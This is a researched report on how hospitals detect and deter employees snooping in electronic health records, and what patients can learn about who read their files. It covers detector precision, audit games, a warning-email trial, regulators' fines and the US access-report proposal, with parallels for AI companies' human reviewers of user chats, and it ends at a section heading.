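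Suppose a hospital's log contains 1,000,000 accesses, and 100 of them are improper. A detector that catches 90% of the improper accesses and wrongly flags 1% of the proper ones would produce 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so its precision would be about 0.9%. An investigator would have to clear about 111 proper accesses for each improper one found.

The trouble comes from the base rate, which is how common improper access is among all accesses. One percent is a low error rate, but here it applies to almost a million accesses. Precision improves quickly if the detector makes fewer false alarms:

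| Share of proper accesses wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Hours to check all alerts, at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 841 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 91 |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% | 16 |

Catching more of the snooping helps precision much less. If the first detector caught all 100 improper accesses, its precision would rise only to 1%. The rate of 100 in a million is also an assumption. At 10 in a million, the first detector's precision without that improvement would be about 0.09%.

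Accuracy, the share of all accesses that a detector classifies correctly, is almost useless for judging how well it finds snooping. A program that never flagged anything would catch no snoopers but still be 99.99% accurate, because snooping is so rare.

Real alert volumes can be as bad as in the example. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) reported that staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center opened records about 1.8 million times per workday, which set off more than 30,000 alerts. Checking one day's alerts at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, a full day's work for more than 300 people.

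### Fixed rules

The simplest detectors are fixed rules, which flag any access to a VIP's record or a suspicious relationship between an employee and a patient. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studied four of Vanderbilt's rules over 56 working days in 2017. The rules flagged employees who had the same surname as the patient, worked in the same department, lived at the same address or lived within half a mile.

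These four rules flagged about 460 of 192,000 daily accesses, counting each pair of employee and patient once a day. In the largest group, about 197 a day, the employee and patient shared only a surname, as when a nurse named Smith treats a patient named Smith. In another 43 a day, they shared a surname, address and neighborhood, and the employee was much more likely to be looking at a relative's record.

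Whether access is improper depends on the hospital's policy. A Boston hospital system forbade employees to open family members' records, but some staff did not know about the rule, according to Menon, Jiang and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting inappropriate access to electronic health records using collaborative filtering*.

A privacy officer can see at once why a rule flagged an access. But rules miss any relationship that isn't in the hospital's data. If a nurse opens the record of an ex-husband who has a different surname and has moved across town, none of the four rules will flag her. The rules would also have missed most of the Nottingham staff who opened the attack victims' records, unless the hospital had put the victims on a watch list.

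*Flagging and Ranking Suspicious Accesses in Electronic Health Record Systems*, a Vanderbilt thesis, noted that many health care organizations used rule-based systems but that nobody had evaluated them empirically. The 2018 study of auditing rules looked for clinical reasons behind flagged accesses. This helps estimate how many alerts are false, but not how much snooping the rules miss.

### Models that learn from labeled cases

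A supervised model learns from past accesses that people have labeled as proper or improper. In *Using statistical and machine learning to help institutions detect suspicious access*, Boxwala, Kim and colleagues (2011) tried this with two months of access logs and other organizational data.

One detection method, logistic regression, gives each fact about an access a weight and adds the weights up. Suppose a model with invented weights starts at −5, then adds 2 for a shared surname, 2 if the patient has had no recent visit, and 1 if the employee has no clinical job. The formula 1/(1 + e^−t) converts the total, *t*, into the probability that the access is improper. A shared surname alone gives a total of −3, or a 5% probability. All three facts together give 0, or 50%. A rule that flags every shared surname would treat the two accesses the same. In a real model, training would set the weights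 to best fit the labeled cases.

Hospital security officers supplied the labels. The researchers then used active learning, in which software selects further cases for the officers to label. Near the end of the study, the hospital system investigated some of the model's predictions. Menon and colleagues report that one employee faced dismissal and others received warnings and retraining. This is good evidence that a learned model can find real snooping, but they don't report how many of those predictions were false alarms.

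### Borrowing from film recommendations

Menon and colleagues added collaborative filtering, which streaming services use to predict which films a viewer will like. Here it predicts the probability that a particular employee's access to a particular patient's record is improper. For example, past snooping on a patient can raise the predicted probability that later access to that patient's record is improper.

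The model gives each employee and each patient a short list of hidden numbers. It calculates how well they match by multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. If an employee's numbers are (2, 0), a patient with (3, 1) gives a match of 6 and a patient with (0, 4) gives 0, so the same employee can look suspicious with one patient and not with another. The model adds this match to a general score for the employee, a general score for the patient and the weighted facts that logistic regression uses.

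The data came from two Boston hospitals, where staff opened records 34.1 million times in six months of 2009. Security officers had labeled only 1,504 of these accesses, and they marked about one in eight of those as violations.

The researchers tested how often each model scored a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen proper access. Logistic regression did so about 97% of the time, and the best versions of collaborative filtering about 99%. Collaborative filtering could also flag nearly twice as many violations before its first false alarm. When the researchers set both models to catch almost every violation, collaborative filtering raised less than a quarter as many false alarms as logistic regression.

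However, these accesses were far from a random sample of the log. With one violation in every eight accesses, a detector that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of proper accesses would have a precision of about 93%, compared with 0.9% in the million-access example.

How the officers chose cases also made the test easier. They tended to label conspicuous violations. They also identified suspicious employees first and then sampled those employees' accesses, so each employee in the data had either only violations or none. A model given employees' identities could memorize which ones had violations, so Menon and colleagues removed individual identities and kept only groups of similar employees and patients. But the model could still do well by recognizing types of employees who snoop, which is easier than picking out one improper access among an employee's hundreds of proper ones.

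The hospital's experts were more interested in the model's color-coded map of risky combinations than in its extra accuracy. One combination paired employees who opened more than 200 records a day with patients who had been dead for over a year.

### Detectors that need no labels

Because labels are scarce, some researchers look for accesses that don't fit the normal pattern. One approach treats employees who open the same patients' records as a social network. According to Menon and colleagues, Chen and Malin (2011) inferred social structures among users and then looked for users who didn't fit them.

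A related method compares everyone who opened one patient's record. Suppose three nurses share many other patients, so each pair of them has a similarity of 0.8. A billing clerk who also opened the record has a similarity of only 0.1 with each nurse. The average over all six pairs is 0.45. Leaving out the clerk raises the average to 0.8, while leaving out a nurse lowers it to 0.33, so the clerk's access is the most unusual of the four.

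The clerk may have been sending a bill. Staff who work across the whole hospital, such as the Michigan nurses who helped with intravenous lines, could look like outsiders almost everywhere. But a nurse who snoops on a patient in her own ward would not stand out. Menon and colleagues noted that Chen and Malin's study and several similar ones had no labeled accesses from a real hospital, so those studies could not report how well their methods detected real violations.

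A language-model method would instead treat the steps in a log like the words in a sentence and flag the improbable ones. Researchers cite EHR-BERT, which Niu and colleagues published in 2024, as the example. Hoang (2026) reports in *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange* that it produced fewer false positives than traditional methods, but that it needs a lot of computing power and its alerts are hard to explain. By Hoang's description, the model's input is clinical events and insurance claim codes, which show what happened to a patient and not who opened the record. Its results are therefore weak evidence about snooping, although Hoang presents it as a way to find abnormal access.

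Another recent approach uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each access pattern and then tries to reconstruct it. Patterns that it reconstructs badly are unusual. A paper on this method, *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*, notes that researchers rarely test detectors on real audit logs.

*Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals* sorted more than 60,000 real transactions at a university medical center into plausible and questionable ones without labeled examples. Hospital staff and outside experts checked the results, and the hospital's data protection officer could then focus on the questionable transactions instead of checking random samples.

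### A simulation from 2026

Hoang simulated a network of eight hospitals and clinics that share records. The smaller of two datasets had about 500 sessions, including 99 planted anomalies of five kinds:

- access from another provider without a referral
- access long after the patient's discharge
- access at night by staff who normally work days
- extremely long or short sessions
- rapid repeat visits to the same record

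The study compared fixed rules with Isolation Forest, a program that repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a session as an anomaly if a few splits are enough to separate it from the others.

According to the abstract, the rules found every anomaly, a recall of 1.00, with a precision of about 0.85. But Hoang wrote the rules to match the definitions of the planted anomalies, so perfect recall would mainly show that the definitions matched. For example, the suggested threshold for late access was 14 days after discharge in both the simulation and the rules.

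The results section contradicts the abstract. In the results, the rules found none of the anomalies in the same dataset, and about 48% in a larger one with 200 anomalies among 1,000 sessions. Isolation Forest found about 23% in the smaller dataset and 9% in the larger one, even though Hoang had given it the share of sessions that were anomalies, which a hospital wouldn't know. Its reported precision of 0.77 is also inconsistent with its 23% recall and false alarms on 7% of normal sessions, which imply a precision of about 0.45.

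Even if the abstract is right, its precision of 0.85 comes from data in which about 20% of sessions were improper. That precision means about 17 false alarms among 401 normal sessions, or 4%. At the same rate, a log of a million accesses with 100 improper ones would produce around 42,000 false alarms, and precision would fall to about 0.2%.

The planted cases also had obvious warning signs. A day-shift nurse who spends two minutes in her ex-husband's record while he is a patient at her hospital would match none of the five patterns.

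Yeng and colleagues also tested detectors on simulated logs. One method had the best precision, 0.655, and another had the best recall, 0.977. When they sorted activity into two classes, malicious and nonmalicious, three methods reached a precision of 0.998. This suggests that a simulation's setup can matter as much as the choice of method.

### Why nobody knows the true recall

To calculate recall, a hospital needs to know how many cases of snooping there were, including those nobody found. Suppose it investigates 200 alerts and confirms 20 cases. Its precision is 10%, but it can't tell from this data whether there were 20 cases in total, which would make its recall 100%, or 400, which would make it 5%.

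Labels also take a lot of work to produce. In the Boston study, officers had to make phone calls, send emails, interview the employee's supervisor and search several computer systems to settle a case. The five minutes I allowed for a check is therefore only enough for a first look.

Officers could generally examine no more than a few hundred cases per review period, and the labeled accesses made up less than 0.01% of the log.

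If officers mostly investigate what their rules flag, a model trained on their labels will also mostly find similar cases. Snooping that the rules never flagged has no label, so a researcher may treat it as proper access and give a better detector a lower score for finding it.

A hospital could check a random sample of the accesses its detector did not flag, but this works badly when snooping is rare. In the million-access example, the detector missed 10 improper accesses among about 990,000 unflagged ones. Investigators would have to check about 99,000 unflagged accesses, on average, to find one of the 10.

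A hospital can estimate recall with less work by checking how many cases discovered in other ways the software had already flagged. If patients' complaints led to 10 confirmed cases and the software had already flagged six of them, its recall might be around 60%. This assumes that the cases patients complain about are typical of the rest. They may not be, because patients are more likely to suspect a former partner than a stranger.

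### Researchers' results and vendors' claims

Companies that sell detection software have an interest in making it look effective, and they often report different measures than researchers do. For example, Fabbri's filtering rate for the Maize Analytics software measures how much work the software saves, not how well it finds snooping.

| Source | Data | Who decided what was improper | Reported result |
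|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and colleagues | 1,504 accesses from two real hospitals | Security officers | Ranked a violation above a proper access about 99% of the time |
| Yeng and colleagues | Simulated logs | The simulation | Best precision 0.655 to 0.998, depending on the approach |
| Hoang | About 500 simulated sessions | The simulation | Recall of 1.00 in the abstract and 0.00 in the results |
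| Fabbri, for Maize Analytics | Customers' logs | No labels reported | Filtered out 95% to 98% of accesses |

Fabbri, who coauthored both Vanderbilt studies by Yan and colleagues, also ran a company that sold software for analyzing the context of accesses. While running it, he told Healthcare IT News that the industry should move beyond counting accesses and focus on their context. He may well be right, since the Michigan test showed how much context can explain, but he also stood to gain if hospitals agreed.

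The vendor Censinet says that confirmed breaches are rare and often go unreported, and that US health systems therefore increasingly train supervised models on simulated misuse. A model trained this way may be good at detecting only the kinds of snooping that were simulated, so a hospital should ask a vendor how the software performed on real cases. The most useful numbers would be how many alerts customers investigated, how many they confirmed, and, of the cases discovered by other means, how many the software had flagged.

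### Choosing what to inspect

Hospitals can't investigate every alert, so they have to choose among them. If a hospital starts with the most serious kind, an employee who knows this can snoop in a way that sets off a less serious alert. Audit games are mathematical models of this problem.

*Audit Games* (2013), by Blocki and colleagues, models a hospital that chooses how to divide its inspections and how severely to punish people it catches. An employee learns the inspection plan and then does what suits them best. The model assumes that the plan is public because a secure system shouldn't depend on secrecy. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several inspectors who can each check only some kinds of cases.

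The Vanderbilt figures can be used in a small example. Yan and colleagues (2019) assigned points to a snooper's gains and losses, using a domain expert's advice. Suppose the hospital gets 43 alerts a day for a shared surname, address and neighborhood, and 197 for a shared surname alone. Suppose also that it can investigate 39 of these 240 alerts, and that an investigation always exposes snooping.

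| | Surname, address and neighborhood | Surname only |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per day | 43 | 197 |
| Snooper's gain if not investigated | 800 | 400 |
| Snooper's loss if investigated | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| **Most serious alerts first:** investigations | 39 | 0 |
| Snooper's average result | −5,367 | +400 |
| **Divided between both:** investigations | 6 | 33 |
| Snooper's average result | −149 | −2 |

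If the hospital checks the most serious alerts first, snooping on someone with the same surname carries no risk. If it divides the same 39 investigations between the two kinds of alert and picks at random within each, neither kind of snooping benefits the snooper on average. For surname alerts, the chance of an investigation is 33/197, or 16.8%. The snooper's average result is therefore 0.832 × 400 − 0.168 × 2,000, which is just below zero.

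Yan and colleagues (2018) tested this idea with seven kinds of alerts from Vanderbilt. Their method checks the kinds of alerts in random order and caps the effort spent on each kind. In their calculations, about 90 investigations a day were enough to deter every potential snooper, even though the hospital averaged about 420 alerts a day. Checking the kinds in a fixed order, with the most damaging first, did very poorly because snoopers could predict it.

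These results are for hypothetical snoopers who are assumed to know the inspection plan and weigh gains and losses rationally. The Nottingham staff don't appear to have weighed them so carefully. Yan and colleagues also made up the gains and losses in the 2018 test and did not examine how much the results depended on them. And an audit game only divides effort among the alerts it receives, so even the best inspection plan misses snooping that sets off no alert.

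### Adding a warning

A hospital can get more from the same number of investigations by sometimes warning an employee before the record opens. Suppose it can investigate only 10% of surname alerts, and an employee who snoops gains 400 points if not investigated and loses 2,000 if investigated. Without warnings, the average gain from snooping is 0.9 × 400 − 0.1 × 2,000 = 160 points.

In the 2019 model, the hospital could instead show a warning for a random 60% of these alerts and investigate only accesses that followed a warning. A snooper who sees the warning then has a one-in-six chance of being investigated, which is just enough to remove any expected gain from continuing. Snoopers therefore continue only in the 40% of cases without a warning. Their average gain is still 160 points, but the hospital prevents 60% of the snooping.

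The warnings can also turn away honest staff. In three months of Vanderbilt's alert logs, people who saw a warning backed out 18.6% of the time. Yan and colleagues (2019) used this rate to estimate the loss from deterring employees who had a legitimate reason for access. Some of the people who backed out may have been snoopers, but we can't tell how many from the rate alone.

A snooper could also keep trying until no warning appeared. To counter this, the researchers reserve a small part of the investigation budget, 1% or 5% in their tests, to investigate people who back out and then try again.

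### Which methods suit AI reviewers

An AI company would find some of these detectors hard to use. Rules about surnames and addresses need personal details that the company may not have, since a user may have given only an email address. A supervised model needs confirmed cases of reviewers snooping, and no company has published any. A small team of reviewers may also produce too little data to show which reading patterns are normal.

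But the company would have far fewer accesses to check. Suppose reviewers open 100,000 conversations and 10 of those readings are improper, the same base rate as in the hospital example. If a check for readings without an assigned case catches nine of the improper readings and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it produces about 109 alerts. Its precision is only 8%, but one person could take a first look at all the alerts in little more than a day.

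## What deters snooping once a log exists?

A log does little to deter snooping if nobody reacts to it. In a trial at an American medical center, 40% of employees who had snooped and heard nothing about it snooped again within seven months, compared with 2% of those who got an email the same night. In surveys, hospital staff who expect monitoring and punishment express a stronger intention to follow privacy rules, but intention isn't evidence of what they do. Several hospitals have kept logs but hardly read them, and regulators have penalized some of them for it.

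### The warning-email trial

Jiang and colleagues studied the 444 employees whom the center's monitoring system flagged between January and July 2018. The center emailed 219 of them on the night of the access and sent nothing to the other 225. It disciplined nobody until the trial ended, because punishment would have interfered with the comparison.

| | Emailed | Not emailed |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
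| Employees who offended again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat violations | 4 | 326 |
| Average violations per employee, including the first | 1.02 | 2.45 |

*The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, MedPath's copy of the trial's registration, includes a sample of the email. It names the patient and the date, states that the Privacy Office is investigating a potential breach, and requires answers to a list of questions within five days. An employee who received it learned that the hospital had noticed the access, that it was against the rules, and that punishment might follow. The trial can't separate the effects of learning these three things. Some employees may not have known that they needed written permission to open a relative's record, and the email may have worked on them more by teaching them the rule than by threatening them.

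Most of the unwarned employees' 326 repeat violations were returns to the same record, and 88 came within 10 days of the first visit. In the registration's sample data, one unwarned employee opened the same patient's record on January 2 and again on January 3. A nurse who checked her father's record daily during his hospital stay could account for several violations.

So the email mainly had to stop people from reopening the same patient's record, which is easier than changing how they treat records in general. The trial provides little evidence on whether an email can change that broader behavior, because only 13 of the unwarned group's repeat violations, and none of the warned group's, involved a different patient.

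### How far to trust the result

Jiang and colleagues call the trial "nonrandomized" but also write that the center randomly selected who got the email, and the trial is registered as randomized. Neither the paper nor the registration explains how people were selected. If the privacy office had tended to email people who looked less likely to offend again, the email would appear more effective than it was. But the two groups were almost equal in size, and a modest imbalance between them could hardly explain repeat-offense rates of 2% with the email and 40% without it.

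The article has other signs of carelessness. Its methods section describes a statistical test of Medicaid costs at nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, which presumably belongs to a different paper. The registered outcome was violations in the 12 weeks after an employee's first one, but the article counts all later violations up to July 31. Employees therefore had anywhere from a few days to offend again, if first flagged in late July, to more than six months, if flagged in January. This variation should have affected both groups about equally.

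One of the three authors, Nick Culbertson, was chief executive and co-founder of Protenus, which sells access monitoring to hospitals and sponsored the trial. Protenus promoted the result in *On-the-Spot Intervention 95% Effective in Reducing Healthcare Employees’ Unauthorized Access to PHI* (2022). The 95% is the relative fall in repeat offending, from 40% to 2%, among people the system had already caught at one hospital.

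The trial doesn't measure whether monitoring deters first offenses. All 444 employees snooped while the monitoring system was running, so its existence alone didn't stop them, though it may have stopped others. The trial also doesn't measure hidden snooping. An employee who got the email could have asked a colleague to look instead, or used a computer that someone else had left logged in, and the system would have attributed the access to that other person.

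Even with these limits, the trial is much better evidence than most hospitals have for their privacy measures, because it counted what people did. Many organizations rely on general training, which can have little effect when researchers test it. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* describes an eight-month randomized experiment with 19,500 UC San Diego Health employees, in which two kinds of security training did little to stop people from falling for fake emails. Being fooled by an email is different from choosing to read a neighbor's record, so this result is a reason for caution about privacy training, not proof that it fails.

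### What staff say would deter them

Hospital employees often say that the log restrains them. In *Exploring the Role of Nursing Ethics in Shaping Information Security Culture*, an interview study, a nurse said she would never lend out her login because the computer links every activity to it. An IT expert called awareness of the audit trail "an additional motive to refrain" from unauthorized access. But people talking to a researcher about privacy have good reason to give such answers, whether or not the log deters them.

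In *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, Kuo, Talley and Cheng (2019) tried to measure which kind of deterrent matters most. In 2015, they asked 303 employees of a large Taiwanese hospital to rate, on a seven-point scale, how severe and certain they thought punishment was, how closely the hospital monitored them, and how firmly they intended to follow the privacy policy.

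The researchers then estimated how strongly each belief was associated with intention while holding the other two constant. An employee whose belief in the certainty of punishment was one standard deviation (0.8 points) above average scored about 0.30 points higher on intention. The difference was 0.34 points for monitoring and only 0.13 for severity. The paper cites earlier research on white-collar offenses that also found the certainty of punishment mattered more than its severity.

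However, the comparison between certainty and severity is weaker than it looks. One statement meant to measure severity, "My hospital disciplines employees who break EMR privacy rules", is about whether the hospital punishes people, not how harshly. It is close to one of the statements for certainty, "If I don't follow EMR privacy policies, I will be penalized." Many employees would give both the same rating, and the two measures were strongly correlated.

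Believing that punishment was certain also mattered less among employees who thought the hospital monitored them closely. Perhaps people who expect someone to notice don't need to think about the penalty. But this interaction explained only one extra percentage point of the variation in intention.

In *Continuance compliance of privacy policy of electronic medical records*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2018) studied habit instead of fear, using a 2016 survey of 312 staff, apparently at the same hospital. They found that employees had a stronger habit of following the policy if they felt able to follow it, thought it useful and had the resources to do so. Those with a stronger habit were more likely to intend to keep following it. If that is right, permissions that force staff into constant overrides may weaken the habit.

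Both surveys used volunteers from departments that agreed to take part, and both measured only stated intention, which employees could misreport. Neither survey compared the answers with the hospital's log, although the hospital presumably had one.

### Hospitals that did not read their logs

Unless somebody reads the log, staff have no reason to believe that the hospital will notice snooping. At Memorial Healthcare System, which ran six hospitals in Florida, someone used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office every day from April 2011 to April 2012, exposing the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of 80,000 people, according to HHS Office for Civil Rights' *$5.5 million HIPAA settlement shines light on the importance of audit controls* (2017).

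Memorial had written policies on staff access, and its own risk analyses from 2007 to 2012 had identified the failure to review logs. A simple comparison of active logins with a list of people who had left would have been enough to detect the misuse. Memorial paid $5.5 million in a settlement that covered 115,143 people. It had first reported two employees to HHS in April 2012, and prosecutors later won convictions (Healthcare Innovation, *Memorial Healthcare Systems Agrees to $5.5 Million HIPAA Settlement*).

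HagaZiekenhuis, a hospital in The Hague, rarely checked its access logs. Its policy was to check the log of one patient's file every two months. From January to October 2018, it made only one check on its own initiative, of a reality television star's record, which 85 employees had opened improperly. It made six more because patients or employees asked. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the hospital €460,000 for checking its logs too rarely and for weak login security (*Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete*, 2019).

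The hospital argued in its defense that checking was slow. An employee had to produce the log, establish who was treating the patient, and decide line by line whether each person belonged to that team. These first steps took about eight hours, a third to a half of the whole job, so a full check took roughly 16 to 24 hours. The hospital therefore planned to check six randomly chosen files a year.

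The regulator found this clearly insufficient for a hospital with 28,500 admissions and 158,000 first outpatient visits a year. It also objected to relying on random samples, because they don't target the accesses most likely to be improper. It approved of the hospital's plan to check all break-the-glass access every week, but those checks would not cover snooping by staff whose normal permissions let them open the records.

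The hospital had also said it was too busy with the celebrity case to start its regular checks. The regulator did not accept lack of resources as an excuse, and added that current technology determines which measures are adequate. As software that matches accesses to appointments and orders becomes more common, hospitals will probably find it harder to argue that checking by hand takes too long.

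### Accounts that don't identify anyone

A log deters an employee only if its entries can be traced to that employee. At Barreiro Montijo, a public hospital in Portugal, the system had 985 doctor accounts for 296 doctors, according to Inside Privacy's *Portuguese hospital receives and contests 400,000 € fine for GDPR infringement*. Doctors could open every patient's file, regardless of specialty. At least nine social workers could also see clinical data, datenschutz notizen reported.

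In July 2018 the Portuguese regulator fined the hospital €400,000. Garrigues' *First penalties imposed under the GDPR in Portugal* reports that €300,000 was for failing to restrict access to records and €100,000 was for a second breach involving the hospital's organizational measures. Sharma's *GDPR Case Study* explains that the hospital pointed to its use of an outside data processing service, but the regulator held the hospital responsible. The hospital said it would contest the fine, and the outcome does not appear to be public.

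Haga had a related weakness. Staff could log in with just a username and password, which a colleague might know. If they used their staff pass, they could log in again at any workstation for the next four hours without entering a PIN, and so could anyone who picked up the pass. An employee accused of snooping could then plausibly blame somebody else.

AI companies that use contractors could easily repeat Memorial's mistake. If a reviewer leaves an outside firm and the firm forgets to tell the AI company, the reviewer's account may keep working. The log would record every conversation opened under the departed reviewer's name.

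### Whether fines change hospitals

The main penalties for unread logs and loose accounts are similar in size in Europe and much larger in the American case.

| Hospital | Penalty | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Memorial, Florida (2017) | $5.5 million | Memorial settled and agreed to a corrective plan |
| Barreiro Montijo, Portugal (2018) | €400,000 | The hospital said it would contest the fine |
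| HagaZiekenhuis, The Hague (2019) | €460,000 | A court cut the fine to €350,000 in 2021 |
| OLVG, Amsterdam (2020) | €440,000 | The hospital did not appeal |

Enforcement Tracker's *Haga Hospital* records the court's reduction of the fine. It also notes that when the regulator imposed the fine, it threatened to charge Haga another €100,000 for every two weeks that the hospital failed to improve its security after a deadline in October 2019, up to €300,000. Unlike a fine for past conduct, this threat gave the hospital a reason to act quickly.

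The Haga fine evidently did not get every other Dutch hospital to comply in time. Seventeen months later, the regulator fined OLVG, in Amsterdam, for the same two failings (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete*, 2020). The law firm VBK noted that the reasoning closely resembled the earlier decision (*Boete AP aan OLVG vanwege onvoldoende beveiligingsmaatregelen*, 2021). Some of OLVG's failings may have predated the Haga fine, though.

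According to Computable, OLVG's chairman, Maurice van den Bosch, objected that the regulator had not let the hospital fix the problems first and that the fine took money away from patient care. He had a point about the money. If checking costs €50 an hour, the €440,000 fine would pay for 440 checks of 20 hours each, though OLVG could have paid for some of those before the regulator arrived. The hospital has since begun checking its logs systematically.

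Courts can also reduce these penalties long after the event. In September 2025 a Belgian appeal court lowered a hospital's fine for its security measures to €50,000, and the regulator took the case to the country's highest court, according to the Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit's *Beslissing ten gronde nr. 166/2024* (2024).

The institution pays all these fines. A nurse tempted to open a neighbor's record is unlikely to think about her employer's liability. If fines reduce snooping, they probably do so by leading managers to pay someone to read the log.

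### What makes punishment credible

Employees judge the risk of punishment partly by what happened to colleagues. If the hospital takes two years to act, they may first see many people snoop without consequence. In the email trial, 88 repeat violations came within 10 days, so a warning that took 10 days to arrive could not have prevented them. But the trial had no group that received a late email, so it does not show how much of the effect came from speed. Kuo and colleagues note that research on deterrence rarely includes the speed of punishment. A hospital could easily test its effect by sending half of its warnings the same night and half after a month, although the delay would expose patients to more snooping, as happened when the center left 225 employees unwarned.

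Dutch hospitals have punished snooping very differently. The 85 Haga employees received official warnings, according to Computable. *Ziekenhuis aansprakelijk voor schade door onrechtmatige inzage medewerkster in patiëntendossier* (2023) reports that the Bravis hospital immediately dismissed an employee for looking at records improperly, and that a court later held the hospital liable for the harm from the snooping and for its own inadequate measures. The Bravis employee may have done something worse, but a hospital can also replace one person far more easily than 85. Employees who open a celebrity's record when many colleagues do the same might therefore expect a mild punishment, but the dismissals at Kaiser and Nottingham show that they can't count on one.

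Rank can also make punishment uneven. A hospital would find it harder to lose a senior surgeon than a clerk, and the surgeon's department head may be a friend. If the surgeon gets a private warning and the clerk is fired for the same act, junior staff will resent the rule and senior staff will have little reason to fear it. No published study appears to compare how hospitals punish senior and junior staff. Hospitals could allow this comparison by publishing disciplinary outcomes by job and type of violation, provided the groups were large enough to prevent individuals from being identified.

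Investigators outside the department are less likely to protect its staff. Haga gave its log checks to the information security officer and the data protection officer. Outside investigators still need the ward's help, because only its staff may know that a nurse was covering for someone that night. The Nottingham trust dealt with this by asking managers first and leaving the judgment to a panel.

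Choosing investigators from outside the department isn't always enough. Haga's management took part in the committee that handled the celebrity breach, and the hospital's own report recommended more frequent log checks. Almost a year later, the hospital had begun only one or two. At an AI company, the head of safety review would be a poor choice to investigate reviewers, since dismissing one would lengthen the queue of flags. A contractor's own managers would have an even stronger motive to find nothing, because the firm could lose its contract over a confirmed case.

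### When fear keeps honest staff away

The threat of discipline can also make people hesitate to open records they need. In surveys that Hystad cites, some Norwegian hospital staff said the log had this effect on them, but the surveys did not establish whether any patient was harmed. Kuo and colleagues support monitoring, but they cite studies in which it lowered employees' trust and worsened their attitudes to work. They advise hospitals to monitor no more than the rules require.

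The email trial can't settle how serious this problem is, because it didn't measure how innocent employees react to such an email. The center later confirmed that all 444 employees had broken the rules. In ordinary use, most recipients could be innocent. If a detector's precision is 8%, a hospital that automatically emails everyone it flags will send about 11 unjustified warnings for each justified one. A nurse who has twice had to answer to the Privacy Office over a routine phone call may hesitate before opening the next record.

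A gentler first message might avoid some of this. The hospital could ask what the access was for, make the question quick to answer, and mention an investigation only if the answer didn't fit the patient's record. Snoopers would still learn that someone had noticed, but it is unknown whether a question would deter them as well as the trial's sterner email did.

For AI reviewers, the danger is that auditing will deter them from reading context they need, mostly the conversations around a flagged message. A reviewer who expects to have to defend opening each extra conversation may read only the flagged message and decide from that. The reviewer could then miss a planned ambush or ban a novelist for writing fiction.

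## What can people find out about who read their records or chats?

American patients usually have no federal right to learn which hospital employees opened their records. Patients in Estonia and the Nordic countries can often look this up online, and sometimes see the employees' full names. EU law probably lets a chatbot user find out when and why an AI company's staff read a conversation, but seldom who read it.

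Patients who can see who opened their records can help catch snoopers. A hospital's software may have no data showing that a clerk used to be a patient's sister-in-law, but the patient would recognize her name.

### The American right to an accounting

Under HIPAA's Privacy Rule, patients can ask a hospital for an "accounting of disclosures" covering the previous six years (HHS, Federal Register, 2011). For each disclosure, the hospital must give the date, the recipient, a short description of the information and the purpose.

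The accounting leaves out viewing by the hospital's own staff because the rule defines a disclosure as information reaching someone outside the organization. If a nurse opens a record at her own hospital, that is a "use", even if she had no reason to look. The rule also exempts disclosures for treatment, payment and health care operations, so the accounting omits much of what a hospital sends to other doctors and to insurers.

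Suppose a patient suspects that her ex-husband's new wife, a clerk at the hospital, has been reading her record. The accounting of disclosures might show that the hospital gave information to a court, but it would not show that the clerk had opened the record, even if she had done so 20 times. The hospital has a separate duty to tell patients about breaches, but it can do so only after discovering them.

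Few people use the right. When HHS asked about it in 2010, almost 30 organizations replied that they had received no requests since the rule took effect in 2003, and more than 90 had received fewer than 20. Hospitals cited the low numbers as a reason not to build anything more elaborate. But some patients had withdrawn their requests after realizing that the list would not include improper access by employees, so the numbers are a poor guide to how many people would request a list that did.

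### The access report that HHS proposed in 2011

In the HITECH Act of 2009, Congress told HHS to end the exemption for treatment, payment and operations when a disclosure goes through an electronic health record. HHS went further. In May 2011 it proposed a right to an "access report" listing everyone who had opened a patient's electronic records in the previous three years, including the hospital's own staff. Each entry would contain:

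- the date and time
- the person's name, or the organization's name if the person's was unavailable
- what information the person opened, if the log recorded it
- what the person did, such as viewing or changing the record, if the log recorded it

The report would not include the reason for the access. The hospital would have to combine the logs of all its systems with those of contractors that kept patient records for it. HHS pointed out that a patient might know someone who worked for a contractor.

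HHS expected the burden to be reasonable. The Security Rule already required hospitals to record and review activity in their systems, so a computer could produce most of the report from existing logs. Most hospitals that responded had told HHS that their systems couldn't distinguish uses from disclosures, so listing every access might be easier than picking out the disclosures.

HHS later reported in the Federal Register that commenters overwhelmingly opposed the proposal. Many wrote that common record systems couldn't produce the report and that upgrading them would be far too expensive. HHS had assumed that the logs contained the information needed for the report, but the Security Rule did not guarantee this. Bloomberg Law's *The HIPAA Accounting NPRM and the Future of Health Care Privacy* called HHS's interpretation of the rule unreasonable and urged HHS to withdraw the proposal.

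Some commenters also doubted, with reason, that patients could make sense of the report. At 50 lines a page, four months of actions on an average infant's record in the Vanderbilt newborn unit would fill nearly 150 pages. Plain-language reasons like those Fabbri and LeFevre generated would make such a list easier to follow. But a patient who suspects a particular person can just search the list for that name, which was the use HHS had in mind.

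A few organizations also worried in 2010 that naming employees could put those employees in danger. The World Privacy Forum's *Public Comments* (2011), however, supported the access report.

HHS never finalized the proposal. A public hearing in 2013 produced much the same objections, and in 2018 HHS announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal because the report would burden hospitals without giving patients meaningful information. It asked for new ideas for carrying out Congress's instruction. Davis Wright Tremaine's July 2026 summary of HHS's planned HIPAA rules included none about the accounting, so the 2009 instruction appears to be still unfulfilled.

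### Countries where patients can open the log

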